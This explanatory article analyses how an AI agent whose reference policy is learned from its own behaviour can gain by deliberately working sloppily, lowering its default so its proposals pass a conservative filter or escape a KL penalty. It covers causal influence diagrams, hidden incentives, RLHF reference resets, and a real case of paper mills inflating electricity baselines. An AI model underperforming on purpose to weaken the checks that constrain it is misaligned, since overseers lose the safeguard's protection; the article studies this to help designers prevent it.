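# Removing an agent's incentive to influence its own reference policy

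## What a reference policy is, and how an agent comes to learn its own

A reference policy, or default, is the behaviour that an artificial agent falls back on and the standard for judging its other options. Designers give an agent a default as a precaution, because an agent with a rough picture of its surroundings can find a plan that looks excellent on its best guess but turns out badly. They tie the agent to behaviour that they trust, or at least know well, and let it depart from that behaviour only when the case for departing is strong. The default may be as simple as doing nothing or handing the decision to a human. In the training of language models, it is usually an earlier version of the same model.

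Many designs learn the reference policy from data, some of which may come from the agent's own behavior. The agent can then sometimes do better by making its reference policy worse, because more of its proposals will compare well with it. Proposed remedies include freezing the reference policy, learning it from episodes the agent does not control, and changing how training assigns credit. Some of these remove the incentive to do this if certain assumptions hold, while others leave the incentive in place and only prevent a particular learning process from finding it.

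### Policies, rewards, episodes and gradients

Most of this work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment step by step, and a number called the reward scores what happens. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines it as a function from each finite history of states and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. The return is the sum of the rewards along one history, with later rewards counting for less, and a good policy has a high expected return. An episode is a stretch of interaction after which the environment resets. In the small grid worlds built for *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), an episode lasted at most 20 steps.

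A language model fits the same description. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, treat it as a policy that turns a prompt into a probability distribution over complete responses, each of which earns a reward. The model's behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. The gradient of the expected reward J is a list of slopes, one for each parameter: how fast J would rise if that parameter went up a little. Training by gradient ascent repeats one small step,

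$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \nabla J(\theta_t),$$

where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. REINFORCE, the basic method of this family, estimates the gradient from responses sampled from the current policy, so it can learn only from what turns up in the sample. If rewards are 0 or 1 and a batch holds no correct response, the estimated gradient is zero and the policy stays where it was.

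### The unanimity rule

The strictest way to use a default comes from economics and is older than most of reinforcement learning. Truman Bewley circulated it as a discussion paper in 1986, and a journal published it much later as Bewley (2002), *Knightian decision theory. Part I*. Standard decision theory assumes completeness: of any two gambles, a person prefers one or finds them equally good. Together with some milder assumptions, that gives the person a single probability distribution over the states of the world. Bewley dropped completeness. What then remains is a set P of probability distributions, and the person prefers one gamble to another only if it has the higher expected utility under all of them. With a default d and an alternative f, the rule is:

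$$\text{choose } f \text{ over } d \text{ only if } \; E_p[u(f)] > E_p[u(d)] \; \text{ for every } p \in P.$$

Economists call this the unanimity rule. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) interprets each distribution as an expert and the rule as saying that the experts should all agree. For an AI agent, the distributions are its candidate models of the world.

Such preferences are incomplete. Very often f does better under some distributions and d under others, and then neither is preferred. Bewley's second ingredient, inertia, is the assumption that a person stays with the status quo unless the alternative is preferable in the strict sense above. People therefore keep the status quo in a great many cases. Bewley acknowledges that inertia is compatible with rationality but does not follow from it, and that it would be "equally rational" to pick an option that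 is unranked against the status quo.

A made-up example shows how much depends on it. An agent has two models of the world, A and B, and one proposal.

| Option | Expected utility under A | Expected utility under B | Proposal against this default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 6 | 4 | |
| Good default | 5 | 5 | Fails: ahead by 1 under A, behind by 1 under B |
| Poor default | 3 | 3 | Passes: ahead by 3 under A, by 1 under B |

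The proposal is the same in both comparisons. For it to pass, the default has to get worse only under B, since the proposal already beat the default under A. A default worth 5 under A and 3 under B would be enough. With the poor default in place, the agent may also adopt a plan worth 3.1 under both models, which is worse than the good default whichever model is true. The rule guarantees an improvement on the default (if the true model is in the set), so the guarantee is weaker when the default is worse.

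In the first of Bewley's three versions of inertia, the status quo is whatever the person had already planned to do, and any alternative the person accepts becomes the new status quo. The theory therefore included a default that moves with the agent's own choices from the beginning. But in this version, the person had given new alternatives probability zero, and so could not have arranged a convenient status quo for them in advance. An AI agent that can foresee next week's proposals could do so.

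### Two roles: filter and term in the objective

Under the unanimity rule, the default serves as a pass-or-fail test for proposals, and a near miss earns nothing. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, apply almost the same rule to reinforcement learning. They start from an imperfect model of the environment with known error bounds, which define a set of possible environments, and look for the policy with the largest improvement over a baseline policy that is guaranteed in all of them. If no policy has a positive guarantee, the baseline stays. They compare the two policies in the same environment. An older, cruder test compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case, and they point out that when the errors are large, even the baseline can fail this test against itself. A more recent statistical version, in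 *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), also favors the baseline, since the best rule keeps the baseline decision whenever the estimated interval for a treatment's effect contains zero.

The default can also enter the agent's objective as a cost. Impact penalties are one family of this kind. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the general form:

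$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \, d(s_t, b_t).$$

Here R_spec is the reward the designer wrote down, b_t is the state that some default behaviour would have produced, d measures the distance between that state and the actual one, and λ sets the weight on that distance. The version by Turner and colleagues compares each action with doing nothing, and penalises the agent for any change in its ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals.

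The other family is far more widespread, because developers train language models this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a learned reward model scores the responses. A policy that maximised the score alone might exploit the reward model's errors, so the objective, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, subtracts a penalty for distance from a reference policy:

$$\max_\theta \; E\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

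The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the trained policy's responses. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the reference is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and the policy is penalized for raising the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference.

If the default is used to filter an agent's proposals, the agent gains from a default with lower expected utility under the models that were blocking its proposal. If the agent is instead penalized for its distance from the default, it gains from a default closer to what it would do anyway, even if that default is no worse. Suppose the trained policy gives some response a probability of 50% and the reference gives it 1%. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 50, or about 0.39 units of reward each time the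 response appears. If the reference probability rises to 25%, the penalty drops to about 0.07, although the response is no better or worse than before.

The remedies also apply differently to the two roles. Changing how training computes its gradients can act directly on a penalty, because the penalty is part of the quantity that training differentiates. If a filter only checks the finished proposal, outside that computation, it has no gradient to change.

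### Where defaults come from

The simplest source of a reference policy is a fixed action that does nothing, the no-op, but someone still has to define what counts as doing nothing. For a system that outputs text, it might be the empty string, the example in *Low impact agency* (2023). *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) allows several definitions of inaction, including following some baseline policy, which then has to be specified too. Having an idle agent is also different from having no agent, because an agent's mere presence can influence its environment, as Lindner and colleagues note. Marklund and colleagues use the no-agent case, and their baseline is the value attained when nobody deploys the agent.

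A human can supply the default instead. To imitate the human, the agent needs a model of how the human chooses actions. If the default is to delegate every decision to the human, the agent can follow it without such a model, but still needs one to judge whether its own plan would be better. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent with a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent takes enough of its most probable world-models to cover, say, 95% of its belief, and finds the plan with the best worst case among them. It then draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how well the mentor would do under them. If the mentor's result beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. Cohen and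 Hutter prove that the agent's performance comes to at least match the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to zero.

In that design, the model of the mentor learns only from the steps on which the agent deferred. So although the agent cannot forge the mentor's choices, its own decisions determine what data it gets about the mentor.

An imitation can also go wrong when nobody tampers with it, so a learned default deserves suspicion even if the agent can't influence it. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied agents with a KL penalty towards a learned imitation of a trusted policy. If the trusted policy never takes a certain action, an imitation that hasn't seen enough to rule the action out might still give it a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that copies the imitation exactly then has zero KL divergence from the imitation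 but infinite divergence from the trusted policy. In new situations, a careful Bayesian imitator has to give some probability to many such actions, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit this. In an experiment with a fine-tuned language model, they found a mild form of the problem, which they call bad but not catastrophic.

The remaining source of a reference policy is the agent's own past behaviour. Petrik and colleagues describe the typical baseline as the policy a company or hospital currently uses. The same thing happens in language-model training through reference resets, in which engineers periodically replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the model being trained.

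### Why designers let the default change

Given these complications, a fixed no-op is probably the sensible choice for a cleaning robot, but it doesn't suit every task. Lindner and colleagues give the standard counterexample of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing likely ends in a crash. They also consider a safe policy written by experts, but writing one takes a lot of time and is not always feasible, and they call the design of a safe default for continuous control tasks an open problem. In other settings a no-op is harmless but uninformative. The designer of a chatbot, for example, learns very little from a blank reply about what an ordinary, acceptable answer would have been.

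*Scaling Up RL* (2025) gives a practical reason for resetting the reference policy. It reports that as training goes on, the KL term may come to dominate the objective and the policy almost stops improving, and that resetting the reference to a more recent snapshot fixes this. Some developers drop the penalty instead. Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for resets. They construct a case in which the starting model produces the best response at least about one time in six, but REINFORCE with a fixed reference first drives that response's probability close to zero, then needs exponentially many steps to recover. A penalty weak enough to permit a near-perfect final policy is also weak enough to allow this. With resets, the penalty can be strong at every stage, because the policy has to move only a short distance from each new reference.

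Resetting the reference policy to the latest trained policy loosens the penalty's hold on the original policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an asymptotic argument for how much. The best policy under a KL penalty is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the penalty coefficient. If this is repeated k times, each time with the latest result as the reference, the weights multiply to exp(kr/β). That is equivalent to keeping the original reference and cutting β to β/k, so ten rounds leave a tenth of the penalty. In the paper's experiments, however, resets gave a much higher true reward than a lower β did, so the equivalence is incomplete and a moving reference is not a mistake in itself.

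### Baseline manipulation

Any procedure that turns data into the next default is a default-learning rule. The data may be demonstrations, feedback or a record of past behaviour. A reference reset, which copies the current policy, is about the simplest such rule. When the data include the agent's own behaviour, each action affects both the current task and the standard that later proposals have to meet.

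Baseline manipulation is acting to change the default because the new default is more favourable to the agent. The agent in the table would be doing this if it did its routine work carelessly so that the default-learning rule would record the carelessness, its default would fall from 5 to 3, and its proposal would pass. An agent that was equally careless because it was badly trained would end up with the same default, and the same proposal would pass, but this would not be manipulation.

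## Finding out whether the agent gains by changing its default

A log of careless work may look the same whether the agent is badly trained or manipulating its default. To tell which, a reviewer has to work out whether the agent would gain from a worse default. That depends on how the designer connected the agent's behaviour, its default and its score, so the reviewer can usually start before training begins.

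### A constructed example

In an invented example, an agent works for two periods and has two models of the world, A and B. In period 1 it does some routine work, either carefully or sloppily. The default-learning rule copies that choice as the default for period 2. The agent can then carry out a project, x, instead of the routine work, but only if x passes the unanimity rule.

| Option | Payoff under A | Payoff under B |
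|---|---|---|
| Careful routine | 3 | 3 |
| Sloppy routine | 1 | 1 |
| Project x | 9 | 2 |

If the agent works carefully, x fails under B because it is worth 2, less than the default's 3. The agent therefore repeats the careful routine, and its total is 6 under either model. If the agent works sloppily, x passes because 9 and 2 are both greater than the default's 1. Its total is then 10 under A and 3 under B.

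Suppose training scores the agent by model A, perhaps because A is the simulator it trains in. Sloppy work then earns 10 instead of 6, because the agent gives up 2 in period 1 for a default that allows x and gains 6 in period 2. But if B is the true model, the agent ends up with 3 instead of 6. It loses 2 from the sloppy work and 1 from doing x when careful work would have been better, which is the kind of mistake the unanimity rule was meant to prevent.

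### Drawing the diagram

The standard tool for finding such an incentive is the causal influence diagram, a graph of what can affect what. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) draws the agent's decisions as rectangles, its utilities as octagons, and everything else as circles, called chance nodes. The arrows show causation and never form a loop. An arrow from rain to wet grass means that making it rain would wet the grass, but wetting the grass would not make it rain. A dotted arrow into a decision marks something the agent knows when it decides.

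The default needs a node of its own. It is easy to leave out, because designers tend to think of it as part of the agent's rules and not as part of the world the agent acts on. In the example, the routine in period 1 has one arrow to that period's payoff and another that starts this chain:

$$\text{routine} \to \text{default} \to \text{verdict on } x \to \text{payoff in period 2}$$

The reviewer now looks for a directed path, one that follows every arrow forwards, from a decision through the default to a utility. The chain above is such a path. According to *Agent Incentives* (2021), an agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can influence its utility through that variable. The path is the graphical test for this incentive. The paper proves that the test is sound and complete, meaning that some choice of probabilities and payoffs produces the incentive exactly when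 the diagram has such a path.

Some of these paths run through people. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues discuss a question-answering system rewarded only for correct answers. Although the system only answers questions, people act on its answers, so there is a path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, the prediction may scare off investors and so come true. A learned default can have the same problem. Even if the default-learning rule uses only human demonstrations, the demonstrators may have picked up habits from working with the agent, and then the diagram needs an arrow from the agent's behaviour to theirs.

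### What the incentive consists of

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain the control incentive by imagining that the agent makes its decision in two copies. One copy affects the world only through the variable in question, here the default, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the copy that works through the default would change the agent's utility, the agent has a control incentive over the default. In the example, this gives four combinations:

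| Work actually done in period 1 | Default in period 2 | Total under A | Total under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 6 | 6 |
| Sloppy | Careful | 4 | 4 |
| Careful | Sloppy | 12 | 5 |
| Sloppy | Sloppy | 10 | 3 |

The agent can't choose the two middle rows, because its default follows its work, but they let the reviewer separate the effect of sloppy work from the effect of a sloppy default. Under A, sloppy work subtracts 2 whatever the default is, and a sloppy default adds 6 whatever the work was.

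Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, put the same idea into a formula. Let X be the variable, let X_d be the value it would have had if the agent had chosen d, and let U with the subscript X_d be the utility that results when X takes that value and everything else stays as it was. There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is some situation pa_D that the agent might face and some alternative decision d for which

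$$E_{\pi^*}\left[\,U_{X_d} \mid pa_D\,\right] \neq E_{\pi^*}\left[\,U \mid pa_D\,\right].$$

Under A, the optimal policy is to be sloppy, which gives a total of 10. Replacing the sloppy default with the careful one lowers the total to 4, so there is a control incentive.

The formula requires only that the totals differ, in either direction. If training scored the agent by model B instead, the optimal policy would be to work carefully, for a total of 6, and substituting the sloppy default would lower the total to 5. By the definition, that is also a control incentive over the default, but it is an incentive to keep the default good. So finding a control incentive doesn't establish a motive for baseline manipulation. The reviewer also needs to know which direction of change in the default would benefit the agent, and the diagram doesn't show this.

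### How far to trust the diagram

A path through the default in a diagram doesn't prove that there is an incentive to change it. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues distinguish the graph, which holds only the arrows, from the model, which adds the probabilities and payoffs. If project x is worth 4 under B instead of 2, the arrows stay the same, but x now passes against the careful default too. Under A, careful work then totals 12 and sloppy work 10 with either default, so the agent gains nothing by changing its default.

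A missing path is much stronger evidence, but only if the arrow is also missing in reality. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues warn that a diagram is often an approximation, and they cite a demonstration that a player can make Super Mario run arbitrary code by pressing the right sequence of buttons. No designer would have drawn an arrow from the buttons to the program. With a learned default, a likelier mistake is that the designer draws the default as fixed while a scheduled job elsewhere in the company retrains it every night on last week's logs.

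For this reason it's also worth checking the value of control, an older and weaker notion, which is what the agent would gain if it could set a variable directly. Carey and colleagues consider this a poor guide to behaviour because it covers things the agent can't bring about. A chess program, for example, would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation. But if the agent would gain from a worse default and only a missing arrow prevents it from getting one, the reviewer knows which arrow has to stay absent.

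The path test is also limited to a single decision by a single agent, with nothing else in the system adapting. Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate this with an actor-critic system, a common design in which an actor learns to choose actions and a critic learns to predict how much reward they will bring. In the actor's diagram, its utility is the critic's prediction, so no path runs from the actor's choice through the state of the world to its utility. Yet the actor behaves as though it had an incentive to control the world, because the critic keeps adjusting its predictions to match the rewards received. A reviewer who drew only the actor would wrongly clear the system. If the critic learns that sloppy work precedes large rewards, the actor will become sloppy, even though its own diagram contains no default.

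Agents also make more than one decision, and Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to apply the test in that case. The reviewer can hold all the decisions but one fixed, although the later ones may adapt. For instance, an agent with a low default might start to propose riskier projects. Or the reviewer can treat the agent's entire policy as one decision. This allows for adaptation, but it no longer shows which of the agent's choices has the incentive behind it, and it works only where there is a single agent.

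### Measuring the gain

Treating the whole policy as one decision suits a trained agent well, because training chooses the whole policy at once, by setting the parameters θ. Write J for the score and b for the default. When the parameters change, the score changes partly because the agent behaves differently and partly because its default has moved:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial b}\,\frac{db}{d\theta}.$$

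The direct effect, ∂J/∂θ, is how much the score changes when the parameters change and the default is held fixed. The product is the effect through the default. It multiplies how far the default moves when the parameters change by how much the score gains per unit of that movement.

In the example, let θ be the probability that the agent works sloppily and b the probability that its default is sloppy. Under A, the expected score is

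$$J = (3 - 2\theta) + (3 + 6b).$$

The default-learning rule copies the work, so b = θ and db/dθ = 1. The direct effect is −2 and the effect through the default is +6, for a total of +4, so training on this score makes the agent sloppier. Under B, the effect through the default is −1 and the total is −3, so training makes the agent more careful.

The same split appears in performative prediction, a branch of statistics that studies models whose deployment changes the data they later receive. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima et al., 2026) gives the example of a shop setting its profit margins. On current sales figures, a higher margin always looks better, and only the indirect term accounts for customers who stop buying. The owner doesn't know how customers will react and has to measure it. The proposed method moves each parameter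 slightly up and slightly down, deploys both versions, estimates the data distribution each produces, and divides the difference between the estimates by the gap between the two parameter values.

With n parameters, that takes 2n extra deployments for each training step, which is infeasible for a large neural network. A reviewer of a learned default can use far fewer, since only a few kinds of behaviour are likely to matter. The reviewer could mix a known share of sloppy work into the logs, run the default-learning rule on them, and measure how far the default moves. Scoring the same agent again with the altered default then gives the other factor. This repeats the two-copies comparison with real components, and neither step requires the agent to have discovered that it can influence its default.

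People who work on performative prediction usually want the indirect term in the calculation. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) describes the common practice of leaving it out, in which the modeller collects data under the current model, treats the data's distribution as fixed, updates the model, and repeats. If this process settles down, it reaches a performatively stable point, a model that is the best one for the data it produces. The paper criticizes this practice because a different model may have a lower loss once its own effect on the data is counted, which is a real defect for the shop. In the running example, careful work is stable in the same sense, because it beats sloppy work by 2 when the default is held fixed. Here the designer would welcome a learner that ignored the indirect term and so settled for a total of 6 when 10 was available.

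A derivative can miss a gain from changing the default, because it describes only small changes, while the unanimity rule is pass-or-fail. Suppose that the agent can set the quality of its routine anywhere from 1 to 3, and that the work is worth that setting under both models. At 3, a slightly lower setting loses a little in period 1 and a little in period 2, and x still fails. The derivative is +2, which if anything is a reason to be more careful. Just below a setting of 2, however, x passes, and the total under A jumps from 4 to about 11. A reviewer who computed the derivative at 3 would miss this jump. For a filter, it is therefore better to find the proposals that the default currently blocks, work out how much worse the default would have to be for each of them to pass, and test changes of that size. A derivative is a much better guide for a penalty on distance from the default, because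 that penalty changes smoothly.

### Present, hidden, revealed, pursued

A score can reward a worse default without a given learner discovering that it does. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides terms for this distinction. The paper is about algorithms that change their own future inputs, such as a news recommender that drives away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

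An incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would increase performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. It is hidden if the learner would not do so even with unlimited capacity and training. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually performs the behaviour.

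In the running example, with model A as the scorer, the incentive to be sloppy is present because sloppy work earns a total of 10 and careful work earns 6. If training credits each period's work only with that period's payoff, the incentive is hidden. In period 1, careful work earns 3 and sloppy work earns 1, so the agent learns to be careful no matter how long it trains. The extra 4 is still available, but the agent can't connect it with what it did in period 1. If training instead credits the agent with the total for both periods, the incentive is revealed. But an agent that never tries sloppy work will never see a total of 10 and may keep working carefully, in which case the incentive is revealed but not pursued.

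One learning process may not respond to an incentive that another process in the same system does respond to. Suppose an engineer trains twenty copies of the agent by the period-by-period method and keeps the copies with the highest totals. The training doesn't teach any copy to be sloppy. But if a few are sloppy by accident, they have the highest totals, so the engineer keeps them and the habit spreads. Krueger and colleagues make the same point about population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst-performing fifth of a group of learners with copies from the best-performing fifth, and their experiments support it.

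Good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence about the incentive. It is equally consistent with an absent incentive and a hidden one, and also consistent with a revealed one that the agent hasn't pursued yet. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it has too little capacity or training, or by luck. They consider hiding an incentive an effective way to shape what a learner does, but they worry that engineers who don't know the incentive is there, or don't know that some feature of the training method is hiding it, will change that feature for an unrelated reason.

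They also note that removing or hiding an incentive doesn't forbid the behaviour, which can still occur incidentally. If the designer wants the default to stay good, removing the agent's incentive to spoil it may not be enough.

### Putting the routine through the unanimity rule

Applying the unanimity rule to the routine as well might solve the problem. Careful work would be the standard in period 1, and the agent could work sloppily only if that gave it a higher total over all periods under every model. This works in the two-period example. Sloppy work totals 10 against 6 for careful work under A, but 3 against 6 under B, so the rule forbids it.

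With a third period added, the agent can also propose a project y, worth 2 under A and 9 under B. The default-learning rule uses only routine work, not projects, so the quality of the work in period 1 sets the default for both later periods. If the default is careful work, x fails under B and y fails under A, so the agent does careful work throughout, for a total of 9 under either model. If the default is sloppy work, both projects pass, and the totals are 1 + 9 + 2 = 12 under A and 1 + 2 + 9 = 12 under B. Sloppy work in period 1 now gives a higher total under both models, so the unanimity rule permits it.

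One objection to the sloppy work is that it needlessly wastes 2, even though both models predict a better result with it. An agent that worked carefully in period 1 and then carried out both projects would total 14 under either model. The rule blocks this because it evaluates x and y separately, and each loses under one of the models. The two gambles are good as a pair, and working sloppily gets them both past the rule.

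The plan also depends on whether y arrives. If it never does, sloppy work followed by x totals only 4 under B, against 9 for careful work. If y arrives with probability q, the expected total under B is 4 + 8q, which exceeds 9 only if q is above 5/8. So the agent has to be fairly confident about proposals that nobody has made yet. The low default also applies to every proposal, including ones that neither model predicts, so a plan worth 1.5 under both models would now pass.

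This result does not depend on the particular numbers. It requires a set of future projects whose losses fall under different models, so that they cancel out in the total, and an agent that plans further ahead will probably find more such sets. Applying the same rule to the routine makes baseline manipulation harder to justify, but does not remove the incentive.

### Influence relative to what?

So far, "the agent changed its default" has meant that the default would have been different if the agent had worked differently. That is enough for the two-copies test, which only compares two of the agent's options. But a reviewer who wants to say that the agent influenced its default, or made it worse, has to say what the default would otherwise have been, which requires a second reference point to compare the default against.

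Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, meet the same difficulty with human preferences, which an AI system may alter while trying to satisfy them. Their answer is to assume an inaction policy, π_noop, that always does nothing. How the person's preferences would develop under it is what they call the natural reward evolution. A policy influences the preferences if it makes them develop differently. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it does so:

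$$P(\xi^{\theta} \mid \pi^*) \neq P(\xi^{\theta} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every optimal } \pi^*,$$

where ξ^θ is the sequence of preferences over time (here θ describes the person and not the agent's parameters). One of their examples has a recommender that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy story costs it 100 in reward, because Bob dislikes it, and later ones earn 100 each, because by then he likes them. If the system maximises reward over more than two steps, its best policy is to keep showing them. Left alone, Bob would have kept his original tastes, so the objective creates an incentive for influence.

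The definition carries over if the sequence of defaults replaces the sequence of preferences, but the result depends heavily on what counts as inaction. Suppose that without the agent, human staff would do the routine work at a quality worth 2, and the default-learning rule would copy them. Relative to this baseline, the sloppy agent influences its default downwards and the careful agent influences it upwards. With the version of x that passes against either default, the careful agent gains nothing from its default. But it still leaves a default worth 3 where the staff would have left one worth 2, so by this definition its objective creates an incentive for influence. If inaction meant continuing the careful work, the same objective would create no such incentive.

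Carroll and colleagues say that their definition is broader than the ones based on causal influence diagrams. It includes influence that is only a by-product of good work. The two-copies test is better suited to a reviewer looking for baseline manipulation, who wants to know whether the agent gains from the change in the default.

The circularity is awkward, since the designer may have chosen a learned default precisely because no sensible form of inaction was available. But the second reference is used only for comparison, so it can be a behaviour that nobody would want the agent to fall back on. Doing nothing at the wheel on a highway is a terrible default, but a simulation can still show what the default-learning rule would have recorded if the agent had done nothing. The second reference must stay fixed, because if the agent could change it too, the reviewer would need a third reference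 to measure that influence. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, and advise more caution about possible influence where defining it is especially hard.

Comparing policies with a fixed baseline doesn't remove the incentive either. Carroll and colleagues propose a test for acceptable influence that closely resembles the unanimity rule. They call a policy "unambiguously desirable" if it scores at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person might have. In the three-period example, with models in place of reward functions and careful work throughout as inaction, the sloppy plan passes, scoring 12 against 9 under both models. Carroll and colleagues also require that no other passing policy be at least as good under every reward function and better under at least one. This would rule out the sloppy plan, because careful work followed by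 both projects scores 14. But as long as the period-by-period filter is in place, the agent can't carry out that plan, and the sloppy plan is still its best option.

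## Freezing the default

The most direct remedy is to fix the default before the agent can affect it. In the two-period example, this removes the arrow from the routine in period 1 to the default in period 2. Suppose the designer has a record of careful work by human staff and freezes it as the default before period 1. Sloppy work then earns the agent 1 in period 1 and 3 in period 2, since project x still fails, for a total of 4. Careful work earns a total of 6, so no learner can gain from sloppy work here, however far ahead it plans.

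Freezing one period later doesn't help. If the designer runs the default-learning rule once, on the agent's own work in period 1, and freezes the result, sloppy work again totals 10 under model A, compared with 6 for careful work. The bad default is now also permanent, whereas a rule that kept learning would have let later careful work raise the standard again. Suppose ten periods follow instead of one, and the agent can carry out x in each. Under A, it gives up 2 once and gains 6 ten times. If B is the true model, it gives up 2 once and loses 1 ten times.

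The safety of a frozen default depends on when the agent could last affect the data, which may be long before an engineer saves the file. If the agent was already running last year, a default frozen this morning from last year's logs is no safer than a learned one.

### Two paper mills and a five-day window

Companies have exploited this kind of window for money. ISO New England, which runs the region's electricity grid, used to pay large customers for drawing less power at peak times. It measured each reduction against the customer's baseline, an estimate of normal use. According to the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), a new customer's baseline was its average use, hour by hour, over its first five business days in the programme. The operator then updated the baseline daily by mixing the old figure with the day's actual use, but it skipped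 any day on which it had accepted the customer's offer to cut back.

The exclusion makes sense, because otherwise a customer that kept its promises would lower its own baseline until it had nothing left to sell. But the exclusion also let a customer whose offers succeeded every day keep its first baseline indefinitely.

Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a mill in Maine, generated part of its own electricity. On the five measurement days in July 2007, it turned its generator down by about 3 megawatts (MW) from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. and bought the missing power, so its draw from the grid rose from about 16 MW to about 19 MW. It then returned to normal operation and offered a reduction on almost every working day, nearly always at the minimum price of $50 per megawatt-hour, which was low enough that the operator almost always accepted. The extra power cost the mill about $10,000. By February 2008, the mill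 had received $379,016 for reductions that FERC found never took place. The baseline did adjust on the few days when the mill's offers failed, mostly because it had missed the deadline, and fell from 19.39 MW to 17.73 MW over the six months.

A larger mill, Rumford Paper, did the same on a consultant's advice, after its managers had repeatedly questioned whether the plan was legitimate. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), Rumford cut its own generation by 30 to 40 MW for the five days. The mill expected to recoup the $120,000 cost within a week of joining, and it received $2,836,419.

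Lincoln argued that no rule had defined normal operation and that its generator was too unreliable to be included in any such definition. Rumford settled in 2013. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) records that Lincoln, by then bankrupt, settled after a court refused to dismiss the case. Both companies accepted the facts without admitting or denying fraud.

The two-copies test separates the two effects in Lincoln's case. Turning the generator down lost $10,000 through the power bill and gained $379,016 through the baseline. FERC reasoned similarly when it called the cut uneconomic and concluded that it served no legitimate purpose. To do so, it needed to use how the mill would have run its generator at prevailing fuel and energy prices as a second reference point.

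A longer measurement window would have been a weak defence. Lincoln spent about $2,000 per measurement day and Rumford about $24,000. If the later payments had stayed the same, inflating the baseline would have remained profitable until the window reached roughly 190 business days for Lincoln and 118 for Rumford. Meter readings from before the mills had heard of the programme would have been much harder to inflate. Using them corresponds to freezing the default before period 1.

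ISO New England instead raised the minimum offer in February 2008, because it estimated that redesigning the baseline formula could take more than a year. The minimum went from $50 to $121 within days. Fewer offers would then succeed, so baselines would update more often, and a mill would have to buy unneeded power repeatedly, rather than once, to keep its baseline inflated. That recurring cost can deter a mill, but it would not deter the agent in the running example, which loses 2 in each period of sloppy work and gains 6 in the next.

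### Freezing a behaviour, a value or a state

Freezing the default early stops the agent from influencing it through the default-learning rule, but the agent may still be able to manipulate the comparison by changing what the default behaviour is worth. Suppose the agent in the running example has another option in period 1. At the same cost of 2, it can disarrange the workshop so that careful work will be worth only 1 in period 2. The default is still the careful routine the designer recorded, but x now beats it under both models, and the agent's total under A is 10 again.

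The designer could freeze the value as well and require every proposal to beat 3 whatever happens to the workshop. That removes the incentive, but the standard can no longer adjust to changes that nobody caused. If a flood reduces the value of routine work to 1, a repair plan worth 2.5 is the better choice, but the filter blocks it.

Researchers studying impact penalties have explored a middle way, comparing the actual world with the world as it would have been under some default behaviour. Turner and colleagues distinguish three such baselines.

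| Baseline | The agent's world is compared with | What the designer holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the start | One state |
| Inaction | The world as it would now be if the agent had never acted | A policy (do nothing) and its starting point |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped its latest action | The policy only; the starting point moves with the agent |

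A starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for changes it did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, so the agent has an incentive to stop them. The inaction baseline avoids this but can give the agent an incentive to undo its own work. In an example from Turner and colleagues, a robot is rewarded for rescuing things that someone threw away by mistake. Without the robot, a discarded vase would have been destroyed, so the robot is penalized for as long as the vase survives. Its best plan is to rescue the vase, collect the reward and then throw the vase away. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because it penalizes the robot for the rescue only once, and from the next step on, the baseline includes the rescued vase.

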